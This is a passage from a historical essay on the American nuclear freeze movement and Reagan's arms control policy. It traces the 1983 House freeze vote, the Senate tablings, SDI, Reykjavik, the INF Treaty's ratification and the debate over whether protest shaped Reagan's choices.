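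Reagan repeated his bargaining argument and called a freeze "a very dangerous fraud", but most of the passage was about morality. The Catholic bishops were finishing their pastoral letter, and some evangelicals had also begun to support the freeze. Reagan was telling religious conservatives that neutrality between the superpowers was a moral failing and that the freeze was a form of neutrality.

The argument was unfair to the proposal. A bilateral freeze assumes that both countries have dangerous weapons, not that their governments are equally good, and freeze supporters would have had little reason to ask for strict verification if they had trusted Moscow. But the speech probably divided the public more effectively than a comparison of missile forces would have. It placed the freeze on one side of a divide that already separated religious conservatives from liberals on abortion and school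 prayer, which Reagan had discussed earlier in the speech.

Two weeks later, on March 23, Reagan announced a research program on missile defense. Santese notes in *The SDI* that the announcement surprised some of Reagan's staff and came as a House vote on the freeze approached.

### The House passes a freeze

The Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a new resolution by 27 to 9. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* reported that four Republicans and all but one of the Democrats voted for it. That was about a third of the committee's Republicans, down from at least 44 percent nine months earlier. The drop is consistent with Republicans uniting behind their president, though the numbers are small and the committee's membership had changed.

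Supporters expected a quick win on the floor. In March the House rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's weapons program and to make the freeze an option for negotiators, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* recounts. Opponents then kept offering amendments, and the leadership postponed the final vote. In a letter now among the White House files at the Reagan Library, Republican consultant Eddie Mahe credited the delay to a lobbying group called the Counter Freeze Committee. Because Mahe wrote the letter partly for the group to quote to the press, it is weak evidence of what the lobbying achieved.

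On April 21 the Democratic leadership moved to cut off debate on most amendments and won 214 to 194. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983), all 214 votes in favor came from Democrats, while 34 Democrats and 160 Republicans voted against. The motion thus had the support of 86 percent of the Democrats who voted. The Speaker, Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, insisted the same day, "This is not a Democratic issue". His opponents replied that the Democrats were turning the resolution into a vote of no confidence in Reagan's arms policy.

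The 86-point gap exaggerates the disagreement about nuclear weapons. Members of Congress normally follow their party on procedure, and a Republican who favored a freeze could still want his colleagues to be able to amend it. But the vote does show that the fight over a popular proposal had become organized along party lines. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat who supported the resolution, complained that the outcome was already settled and that it was "basically a message to the president", according to Illinois Periodicals Online. Republicans had less reason to help send such a message than to help write an arms policy.

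On May 4, 1983, after more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks, the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149. It won the votes of 84 percent of Democrats (218 to 43) and 36 percent of Republicans (60 to 106). Republican support in the full House had more than doubled since August 1982, even though President Reagan was now attacking the freeze harder than ever.

The resolution's text had changed a great deal. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* lists the terms the House had agreed to. American negotiators were to pursue an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze, but until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could keep modernizing and deploying its weapons. It could also proceed with the new missiles that NATO planned for Europe. The House left submarines out of the freeze and endorsed a research program to assure American "nuclear deterrent superiority",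 an odd addition to a proposal based on rough equality.

Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters won their most important change, by 221 to 203. Under this amendment, a freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The 203 votes against it nearly matched the 202 votes for the freeze the summer before, although the House now had 26 more Democrats. At least 75 of the 278 members who voted for the final resolution had not voted against the amendment. Some of them may have thought a deadline for reductions improved the freeze; Forsberg also wanted reductions to follow. Even so, core support had hardly grown, and the larger majority came mostly from members who liked or accepted the weaker text.

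Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but said he could not responsibly support it (Reagan Library, 1983). He would almost certainly have vetoed it if the Senate had passed it.

### The Senate sets it aside

Republicans controlled the Senate, so Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill the government needed, which raised the limit on federal borrowing. On October 31, 1983, senators voted 58 to 40 to table the amendment, setting it aside without voting on it directly. Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, made the motion. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* records the result.

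Republicans held 55 seats, so at least three Democrats must have helped defeat the freeze. Most Democrats probably sided with Kennedy, because otherwise his 40 votes would have had to include at least 18 Republicans, about a third of the party's senators. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported that the senators also signaled support for "build-down", a plan Reagan favored, under which each country would retire more than one old warhead for every new one. This again let Republican senators vote against the freeze and for arms reductions on the same day.

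Kennedy tried again on October 5, 1984, a month before the presidential election, with another bill on federal borrowing. He lost by 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*. The freeze received two more votes than it had a year earlier.

### The Democrats take it up

While Republican leaders were rejecting the freeze, Democrats had good reasons to adopt it. It was popular, and it let them oppose Reagan's nuclear program without seeming to oppose defense in general, since the Soviets would have to freeze their arsenal too.

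By 1984 all the major candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination supported a freeze. Alan Cranston, the California senator who had counted votes for SALT II, centered his campaign on ending the arms race and dropped out after the New Hampshire primary. Because his rivals also supported the freeze, voters who cared about it could choose among the candidates on other grounds, so his defeat doesn't show that Democratic voters disliked it.

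The Democrats nominated Walter Mondale, who had been Carter's vice president. Their platform, adopted in July 1984, called for temporary halts to the testing and deployment of certain weapons, including new long-range missiles, as long as the Soviets did the same. The halts were meant to lead to negotiations on a comprehensive freeze, the goal Forsberg had set out in the Call four years earlier.

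In *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, Heaney (2024) measured how far each party moved by coding every paragraph on nuclear weapons in the two parties' platforms, for example as supporting arms control or as calling the other party weak on defense. He subtracted the number of antinuclear codes from the number of pronuclear ones and adjusted for the platform's length. In 1980 the Democrats scored roughly neutral and the Republicans strongly pronuclear. In 1984 the Democrats "plunged sharply" in the antinuclear direction, while the Republicans became somewhat less pronuclear. By this measure, the gap in 1980 came mostly from the Republicans' pronuclear position, and the Democrats' shift kept it wide in 1984.

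Heaney also tested whether party platforms shifted with protest, which he measured by the number of New York Times articles about antinuclear protest in the year before each election. When there was more coverage, Democratic platforms were more antinuclear and Republican ones were, if anything, more pronuclear. In his model, a one-standard-deviation rise in coverage is associated with a shift of about 2.5 points in the antinuclear direction for Democrats and 3.5 points in the pronuclear direction for Republicans. This suggests that a protest movement can push the parties apart even if it tries to appeal to both.

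Heaney acknowledges that his data can't establish this. They cover only 20 elections, he did all the coding himself, and protesters may respond to platforms as well as influence them. The largest wave of protest coverage by far came during the freeze era, so the result may depend heavily on a few platforms from those years. The Republicans also don't fit the pattern in 1984, when they moderated their position after the biggest protests in the series.

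### Freeze Voter '84 and the movement's dispute

Forsberg's original plan left electoral politics until last, and by 1983 many activists thought it was time to begin that work. They formed Freeze Voter '84, a political action committee, to raise money and find volunteers for candidates who supported a freeze. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign stayed formally separate from the committee.

Those who favored this step could argue that lobbying had achieved little. After three years of petitions, referendums and rallies, the House had passed a nonbinding resolution full of exceptions, the Senate had rejected it, and President Reagan had said he would not support it. A fourth year of the same work was unlikely to produce a treaty while Reagan was in office and Republicans ran the Senate.

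Other activists feared that the movement would lose more than it gained. Volunteers who spent 1984 working for candidates would not be organizing in their own towns, where the freeze had won its broadest support. Politicians could adopt the freeze's name while weakening its terms, as the House had just done. And working to elect a pro-freeze president meant helping a Democrat defeat Reagan, which would confirm what his supporters already said about the movement.

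Both sides had a point, and by 1984 the movement had no good option. Working for Mondale would have made the freeze look more like a Democratic cause. Staying neutral between a candidate who supported it and a president who called it a fraud would have shown politicians that they could oppose the freeze without political consequences. The movement might have avoided the choice if more Republicans like Mark Hatfield had been willing to defend the freeze against Reagan, but few Republicans in Congress were.

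### Whether ordinary Republicans followed their leaders

Public support for the freeze barely changed while politicians were dividing over it. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, virtually the same as six polls in 1982. In the fall of 1984, Gallup still found more than 70 percent in favor of an agreement with the Soviet Union for an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

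These steady totals suggest that most ordinary Republicans had not followed Reagan in opposing the freeze. About a quarter of adults called themselves Republicans at the time. If a third of them had switched from supporting the freeze to opposing it after the "evil empire" speech, national support would have fallen by about eight points, enough to show up in an average of several polls. Growing support among Democrats and independents could have hidden that drop, but only if the two changes happened to cancel out.

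The 1984 election result allows a better estimate of support for a freeze among Reagan's voters. Reagan won about 59 percent of the vote and Mondale about 41 percent. If 72 percent of voters favored a freeze, as in the polls, and all of Mondale's voters were among them, then the other supporters, 31 percent of the electorate, made up just over half of Reagan's voters. If only 85 percent of Mondale's voters favored a freeze, the share among Reagan's voters rises to more than 60 percent. Many of those people were independents or Democrats, and polls of all adults don't describe voters exactly. But the figures make it unlikely that Republican voters had turned against the freeze as firmly as their leaders had.

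The wording of the polls explains part of the difference. "Verifiable" implied that cheating would be caught, and "agreement" implied that the Soviets would stop as well. In a New York Times and CBS News poll in May 1982, support fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent when people were asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. Reagan said that any freeze at current levels would do that. A Republican could therefore tell a pollster that he favored a freeze and also believe Reagan about the Soviet lead, without seeing a contradiction. Republican congressmen had done much the same when they voted for Broomfield's version of a freeze.

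The freeze divided politicians by party much more than it divided the public. Someone who knew only a House member's party could guess his vote on the August 1982 substitute about four times out of five, but knowing that a neighbor was a Republican would have helped much less in guessing what he would tell Gallup.

### Forty-nine states

On November 6, 1984, Reagan carried every state except Minnesota, Mondale's home. He won all nine states that had approved a freeze two years earlier, including Massachusetts, where the movement had won its first votes, and Rhode Island, which he had lost in 1980.

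Paul Simon of Illinois and Tom Harkin of Iowa, both House Democrats who supported the freeze, took Senate seats from Republicans. But both campaigned on many other issues, and Republicans kept control of the Senate.

Millions of people evidently supported a freeze and still voted for Reagan, who had done more than anyone to stop it. The economy was growing fast and inflation had fallen, and for many of them this mattered more than the freeze. In a poll or referendum, they could support the freeze without giving up anything else. In a presidential election, they had to weigh it against everything else they wanted from a president, and most chose Reagan.

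They also didn't have to think of him as an opponent of arms control. The 1984 Republican platform said more in support of it than any other Republican platform from 1944 to 2020, the period Heaney studied. A voter who mainly wanted fewer nuclear weapons heard both candidates promise them, by different means. The Democrats had adopted the freeze, but they had not persuaded the country that only a Democrat could reduce the danger of nuclear war. Heaney finds that after Mondale's defeat, Democratic platforms largely left nuclear weapons to the Republicans through the end of the 1990s.

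## 1981 to 1988: Reagan's arms reductions and the conservative revolt

Voters who heard Reagan promise fewer nuclear weapons in 1984 had some reason to believe him, because he had been proposing cuts to the Soviet Union since his first year in office. Each time, he argued that American strength would win the cuts. His critics suspected that he chose terms Moscow would refuse so that he could keep building weapons.

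### The zero option and START

Reagan made his first offer on November 18, 1981, twelve days before talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in Geneva. These missiles could fly between Western Europe and the Soviet Union but not across the Atlantic. NATO planned to station 572 American missiles in Europe, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. According to the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013), Reagan offered to cancel this deployment if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, which carried about 1,100 warheads.

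Under the zero option, the Soviets would trade missiles they had for missiles the United States had not yet deployed. Many arms control specialists dismissed it as propaganda. Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse* later reported that Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had argued for a deal that left each side with a smaller number of missiles. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1981) wrote that his speech proposing the zero option had gone down wonderfully everywhere but Russia, where the state news agency was "screaming bloody murder".

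A freeze agreed in 1982 would have left the Soviets with about 600 intermediate-range missiles and the Americans with none in Europe. Reagan's zero option would also have kept the American missiles out, but it would have eliminated the Soviet ones. For a West German within range of an SS-20, Reagan's proposal was better, provided Moscow would accept it. But it did not cover long-range weapons, which both countries were still building and would have had to stop building under a freeze.

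Reagan proposed reductions in strategic arms on May 9, 1982, in a speech at Eureka College, his alma mater in Illinois. He renamed the SALT negotiations START, for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks. The proposal had taken him nearly 16 months, and Time reported that critics were starting to wonder whether it should be called STALL. According to the text at the Reagan Library (1982), the United States and the Soviet Union would each reduce the warheads on their ballistic missiles by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of the remainder on land. In a later phase they would accept equal limits on other forces, including throw-weight, the payload that missiles can lift.

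Edward Rowny, who negotiated for Reagan, stressed that the proposal counted warheads, whereas SALT had counted launchers, an old complaint about that treaty process. The terms also favored the United States. The Soviets kept most of their warheads on land, so the limit on land-based warheads would have forced them to rebuild their arsenal around submarines. Limits on bombers, where the United States led, were left for the later phase.

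Reagan responded in a televised address on November 22, 1982, less than three weeks after voters in eight states had endorsed a freeze. He said that START would eliminate some 4,700 warheads and 2,250 missiles (Reagan Library, 1982). In the same address he announced that he would put the new MX missile in silos near Cheyenne, Wyoming. He saw no contradiction, because he usually argued that the Soviets would give up missiles in exchange for relief from American ones.

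Reagan cited a precedent from 1969, when the Soviets agreed to negotiate about missile defenses only after the Senate had narrowly voted to fund an American system. The example is weaker than he made it sound, since the two governments had already announced plans for arms talks in July 1968. But with this argument, Republicans could support both deep cuts and new missiles.

### The missile shield and the change of tone

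On March 23, 1983, Reagan spent most of a televised speech on the Soviet buildup and the need for a larger defense budget. He also attacked the freeze again, saying it would make Americans "less, not more, secure" (Scanalyst, *It Was Forty Years Ago Today*, 2023). Then he announced research into a defense against ballistic missiles, which he hoped would one day make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Star Wars Speech*, 2004).

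Reagan's administration called the program the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, and its critics called it Star Wars. Its planners hoped to attack missiles as they rose, coasted through space and fell toward their targets. SDI appealed to the same fear of nuclear war that had brought protesters to Central Park, but it offered protection that did not depend on Moscow's good faith. It would not directly remove any warheads.

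Average support for a freeze was the same in 1983 as in 1982, so the polls don't support the claim by the Center for History and New Media at George Mason University that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) dissuaded many Americans from supporting the freeze. SDI did give Reagan a vision of his own to set against the freeze. By the end of the century, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing a working system.

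The first American missiles reached Europe in late 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. On January 16, 1984, Reagan addressed the Soviets in a new tone. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children and jobs rather than their governments. He offered no new cuts, but he said he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms", according to the text at the Reagan Library (1984).

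Reagan said the time had come to talk because the country was in its strongest position in years. Soviet leaders would compromise only if they got something in return, he said, and America could now offer it. These passages let him tell conservatives that he was benefiting from three years of rearmament. Without them, a Democrat giving the same speech would have sounded much like a supporter of détente.

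### Geneva and Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. They agreed that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, but signed no arms treaty. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that many American officials treated this as propaganda, while Reagan welcomed it. In September Gorbachev complained in a letter to Reagan that the two governments had not moved "an inch closer" to an agreement, and suggested a quick meeting.

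Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12, 1986. The Americans expected mainly to prepare for a later summit, but Gorbachev proposed a package, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes. Both sides would halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the Soviets would limit those they kept in Asia. In return, both would observe the 1972 ABM Treaty for ten more years and confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories.

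By the last afternoon, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing cuts of far more than half. The State Department's notes, *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), show that Reagan proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev wanted to include bombers. Reagan replied that he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it." Then they returned to missile defense, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

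Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where the United States could test missile defenses. Reagan promised to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years, but his administration read the treaty as permitting some tests outside the laboratory. Gorbachev refused to sign unless the agreement restricted testing to the laboratory.

Gorbachev cared so much about missile defense because deeper cuts in nuclear arsenals would make a defense more valuable, and make it more dangerous for one side to get it first. An American shield that could stop 1,000 warheads would hardly matter against an arsenal of 8,000, but it could stop everything if an agreement had already cut the Soviet arsenal to 1,000. Gorbachev told Reagan that a space-based system would let the United States destroy the Soviet nuclear force.

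Reagan thought this made no sense, because nobody could deploy the shield for ten years, and by then there would be no missiles left for it to stop. He wanted it as insurance against cheating, or against a madman who might build nuclear weapons later. He often compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Reykjavik File*, 2006). When he offered to share the technology, Gorbachev scoffed that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines.

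Both men gave up a great deal for a system that existed only on paper. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply with decoys and extra warheads, if it ever worked. Reagan conceded during the talks that the United States might never build it. But a Soviet adviser pointed out overnight that eliminating missiles while the other side tested defenses would take "an exceptional level of trust", which the two governments did not have.

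Reagan also gave a political reason. He told Gorbachev that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, that the right wing was already attacking him, and that accepting the word "laboratory" would hurt him badly at home. Reagan had a motive to exaggerate his troubles because he was asking for a concession, but conservatives did turn on him the following year over a much smaller agreement.

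Even if the leaders had agreed on wording, the plan might not have survived in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. A presidential directive in November kept the goal of eliminating those missiles but left out what Reagan and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons. By October 30 Gorbachev had moved toward allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton judge that this came too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan.

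### The INF Treaty

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused to agree to any part of the package without the rest. On February 28, 1987, the Soviet Union said it would accept a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, according to the official narrative published with the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. This removed SDI as an obstacle to an agreement on these missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8.

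The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers (roughly 300 to 3,400 miles). According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, both countries had to destroy these missiles and their launchers within three years of the treaty taking effect. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The result was close to what Reagan had asked for in 1981, but it also covered shorter-range missiles that his first offer had not mentioned.

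Reagan could fairly say that he had held out for six years and got his terms. But the treaty was small compared with what he and Gorbachev had discussed at Reykjavik. The missiles it covered carried only about 4 percent of the superpowers' warheads, according to Alan Cranston in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Both countries could also keep the warheads. The Americans had insisted on this, partly to save scarce nuclear material and partly to hide their designs from Soviet inspectors, according to Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle*.

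Earlier agreements had relied on satellites, but this treaty let American inspectors watch the Soviets destroy missiles and make up to 20 short-notice visits a year during its first years. Inspectors would also live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, while a Soviet team did the same in Utah. The Votkinsk plant mattered because it made both the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a very similar-looking long-range missile that remained legal. The Soviets agreed to open the SS-25s' shelters so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

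The INF Treaty applied Forsberg's reasoning about verification to one class of missile, since any SS-20 found after the deadline would be a violation. By accepting inspectors, the Soviets also weakened the Republican claim that nobody could verify a freeze. But monitoring one class of missile was a much smaller job than monitoring every warhead plant in both countries.

The INF Treaty still allowed both governments to test warheads, launch submarines and build new long-range missiles, all of which a freeze would have stopped. The first treaty to reduce those long-range weapons came only under Reagan's successor (Brookings 2016). A Republican senator could therefore reject the freeze in 1983 and support the INF Treaty in 1988 without contradiction.

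### The revolt on the right

Conservatives had admired Reagan for his bluntness about the Soviet threat. *Fallacies of the Freeze People*, an essay on Phyllis Schlafly's website, praised him as the first president in more than ten years to tell the truth about the military balance. In December 1987, some conservatives decided that he was no longer telling the truth about it.

On December 4, four days before the signing, Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a grassroots lobbying group, called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". He and Richard Viguerie, a direct-mail fundraiser for conservative causes, were announcing an Anti-Appeasement Alliance to oppose the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. Viguerie said Reagan was now allied with "his former adversaries, the liberals, the Democrats and the Soviets". Reagan had provoked them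 the day before by telling television anchormen that some of the treaty's opponents had accepted, deep down, that war was inevitable.

The alliance began with about 25 names, and its leaders were not typical Reagan supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* reported that Viguerie had backed two of Reagan's rivals for the 1980 nomination and that Phillips had long been one of his harshest critics. Their break with him is weak evidence of what most conservatives thought.

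*National Review*'s opposition mattered more because the magazine had championed Reagan for years. It devoted a whole issue to the treaty, titled "Reagan's Suicide Pact". Its editor, William F. Buckley, sent Reagan the first copy and wrote that he and his colleagues needed, for the first time, to take very serious issue with him. The columnist George Will mocked "the cult of arms control" and wrote that the Soviets wanted victories while Americans wanted treaties. Henry Kissinger, whose détente Reagan had attacked in 1976, warned that Reagan was undoing 40 years of NATO.

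The most serious objection concerned the defense of Europe. The Soviet bloc had far larger conventional forces there, and NATO relied partly on nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Haig, by then a candidate for president, argued that removing the missiles would make the Soviet advantage in conventional forces more important and could weaken the alliance. Representative Jack Kemp (1987) had argued against the agreement that June in *INF Arms Control*, whose full title warned of danger to NATO's future.

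Reagan had supplied part of this argument. In his 1981 speech he called the planned missiles a "vital link" between the forces in Europe and the long-range arsenal in the United States. But he offered to give them up in the same speech, and few of his supporters complained then, perhaps because they assumed the Soviets would never agree. In 1987 he answered, in remarks published by the Reagan Library (1987), that hundreds of short-range battlefield weapons remained in Europe to offset the Soviet advantage, and that he would not bargain over those until conventional forces were equal. This was a reasonable reply on deterrence, but it did not restore the link between the forces in Europe and the American arsenal.

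Other critics distrusted any agreement with Moscow. Kemp wanted the Soviets to comply with earlier treaties before the United States signed another. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who led the opposition in the Senate, called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", according to Papers Past's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*. Conservatives had said similar things about the freeze, but now they were saying them about a president whose toughness they had always praised.

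### What Republican voters thought

Of the six Republicans running for president in 1988, only Vice President George Bush fully supported the treaty when Reagan signed it. Kemp, Haig, the evangelist Pat Robertson and Pete du Pont, a former governor of Delaware, opposed it. Robert Dole said he wanted to read it first.

Their voters had fewer doubts. A CBS News and New York Times poll found that 63 percent of Republicans liked the treaty, compared with 62 percent of all adults. An NBC News and Wall Street Journal poll of likely voters in the first two states to choose a nominee found that 77 percent of Republicans in Iowa and 74 percent in New Hampshire supported it. After the summit, 72 percent of adults wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty and 11 percent did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets*.

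Four candidates opposed a treaty that 63 percent of Republicans supported. Time attributed this to the crowded primary. Kemp, Robertson and du Pont were far behind Bush and Dole, and their best hope was to win over the most committed conservatives. In a crowded field, a candidate with little support could do well by becoming the favorite of the Republicans who didn't support the treaty.

The strategy had limited potential. *GOP*, a Los Angeles Times analysis, put the treaty's four opponents at about 20 percent of the Republican electorate combined, against 65 to 75 percent for Bush and Dole. Those figures measure support for candidates, so they are only a rough guide to opinion on the treaty. Dole endorsed the treaty on December 17, standing beside Reagan.

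Reagan's backing was a strong signal to Republican voters and probably increased their support for the treaty, but the polls don't prove that it did. About half of his own voters, and perhaps more, had favored a verifiable freeze in 1984 while he was campaigning against it. Many ordinary Republicans seem to have liked a verifiable agreement with Moscow no matter who proposed it. The treaty's terms were also unusually good for the United States, and pollsters never asked Republicans what they would think of the same terms from a Democrat.

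### Ninety-three to five

Reagan's endorsement made a clearer difference among politicians. In May 1983 only 36 percent of House Republicans who voted supported a heavily amended freeze. In April 1988 the House endorsed the INF Treaty in a symbolic vote of 393 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), so nearly every Republican who voted must have backed it.

The decision was up to the Senate, which Democrats had controlled since the 1986 elections. Helms and his allies could not find the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty. An amendment needed only a simple majority, so they hoped to attach one that would force new negotiations.

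Helms began by claiming that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev led the Communist Party, not the Soviet government. The Senate set this claim aside by 91 to 6, as Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565* (1988) records. Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, wanted to delay enforcement until the two countries had also ratified cuts in long-range weapons. He lost by 81 to 5, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 574* (1988). His amendment would have postponed the only reduction on offer, though a freeze supporter might have liked the sound of it.

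Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, did better with a proposal to stop either side from building missile stages that resembled or could replace those of a banned missile, but he still lost by 68 to 26, according to Voteview (1988). His concern was fair, given how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 were. But at least 19 of his 26 supporters later voted for the treaty, so many more senators worried about cheating than were willing to reject Reagan's agreement.

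Democrats had their own reasons to slow the treaty down. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), they had to work out how to save it from Helms without helping Bush's presidential campaign. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, found wording that he thought might let the Soviets produce a key part of the SS-20, and American negotiators had to return to Geneva to fix it. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow more SDI testing, so Democrats also sought and won a condition that no president could change this treaty's meaning without the Senate's approval. Twenty Republicans supported the condition.

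On May 27, 1988, two days before Reagan arrived in Moscow, the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5. Helms, Humphrey, Wallop and Steve Symms of Idaho were the only Republicans who voted against it, and Ernest Hollings of South Carolina was the only Democrat. More than nine in ten voting Republicans supported it. The difference in support between the parties was about seven points, compared with 48 points on the final House vote on the freeze.

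Republicans accepted restraint from Reagan without accepting the freeze or the people who campaigned for it. Dole had made the motion that killed Kennedy's freeze amendment in 1983. As Republican leader in 1988, he helped bring the INF Treaty to a vote and called it "really America's treaty". The vote did not commit him or his party to stopping the next missile, or to listening to the activists who had wanted to. Bush was more explicit in 1992, when he said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" (quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*). He credited the treaties to peace through strength, an explanation that Wittner and several former Soviet leaders reject.

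## Whether the freeze movement changed Reagan's policy

Bush and Wittner's disagreement matters to any later movement. If protesters pushed Reagan into arms control, a movement can change policy under a hostile president even after the other party has adopted its cause. The freeze is a much less encouraging model if Reagan would have acted the same way without them, or if the important decisions were made in Moscow.

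Between 1981 and 1988 Reagan changed how he talked about nuclear war, how soon he would negotiate, what terms he offered and what he finally signed. Protest could have affected some of these and not others, and part of the dispute comes from treating them as a single policy.

### Pressure from protesters

The White House took the freeze seriously. According to Wittner, its communications director, David Gergen, recalled that many officials there saw the movement as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's plans for the military. Robert McFarlane ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and told each of them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, finds that the White House was preoccupied with the politics of the freeze and gave little thought to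 it as a policy.

Officials' statements to Wittner about weapons funding are better evidence that the movement changed Reagan's policy than the administration's hard fight against it. Reagan wanted 200 MX missiles, and Congress paid for only 50. McFarlane explained that winning appropriations took political support, and that this required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". According to Wittner, George Shultz warned Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations. On this account, protesters worried members of Congress, who controlled the money for missiles, and Reagan had to negotiate with Moscow to get that money.

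Protesters also put pressure on Reagan through the European allies. At the end of 1982, Shultz told him that allied governments could not withstand the opposition to the new missiles unless Washington took reasonable positions in the talks. By March 1983, Shultz had persuaded Reagan to shelve the zero option and offer equal numbers of missiles instead.

Much of this relies on what officials remembered years later. David Cortright, a peace researcher and longtime disarmament advocate, gives part of the credit for the MX vote to a separate campaign against the missile. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, still argues that citizen activism moved the government toward arms control. Writing for the Kroc Institute, he points out that the administration moderated its language before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev therefore can't have caused the softer tone, but Reagan's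 own beliefs or the approaching election could have.

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, has tested the claim most systematically. He studied three waves of American protest in detail: against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, against missile defenses in the late 1960s, and for the freeze. He also statistically analyzed when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, allowing for other influences. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks.

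Knopf's case studies led him to a more limited conclusion about the freeze. Reagan's administration had wanted to delay new talks until it had modernized its nuclear forces. Pressure from the movement led it to negotiate with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and to hurry its own proposals, but the talks were not about a freeze. Once serious bargaining began, protesters had little influence on the details, according to *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018). The earlier movement against nuclear testing had more influence over what was negotiated. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, and protest at home and abroad led his administration to give a test ban top priority.

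Washington opened strategic arms talks only a few times during the Cold War, so the statistical result depends on few episodes. Protest tends to grow when people fear war, and that fear could push a president toward talks even without protests. Knopf's finding that protesters barely affected the terms is somewhat more convincing because he had organized for the freeze as a student and worked against the MX missile as an intern.

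### Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons

Paul Lettow, a historian who has also served on the National Security Council staff, argues in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2006) that Reagan did not need outside pressure to oppose nuclear weapons. Lettow dates Reagan's hatred of them to 1945. That December, Reagan planned to help lead an antinuclear rally in Hollywood and read a poem there, but his film studio forbade it. By 1963 he was arguing that the Soviets could not keep up in an arms race and would therefore agree to deep cuts. When scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed him designs for missile defenses in 1967, he liked the idea but didn't endorse the designs, because they relied on nuclear explosions to destroy incoming missiles.

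The freeze movement cannot have caused beliefs that Reagan held decades before it existed. Lettow also reports that Shultz was the only senior official who sympathized with the goal of abolition, and that many of the others tried to talk Reagan out of it or make it unattainable. If his talk of abolition had been only public relations, his advisers would have had little reason to resist it.

But a belief dating from 1945 can't explain why Reagan changed his approach in 1982 or 1984. He had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, and by November 1981 his administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, the group that had led the fight against SALT II. Lettow sees no contradiction, because Reagan believed that the United States had to build up first and negotiate afterward. Almost any behavior would fit this explanation, though, because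 a refusal to negotiate counts as the first stage and a willingness to negotiate as the second.

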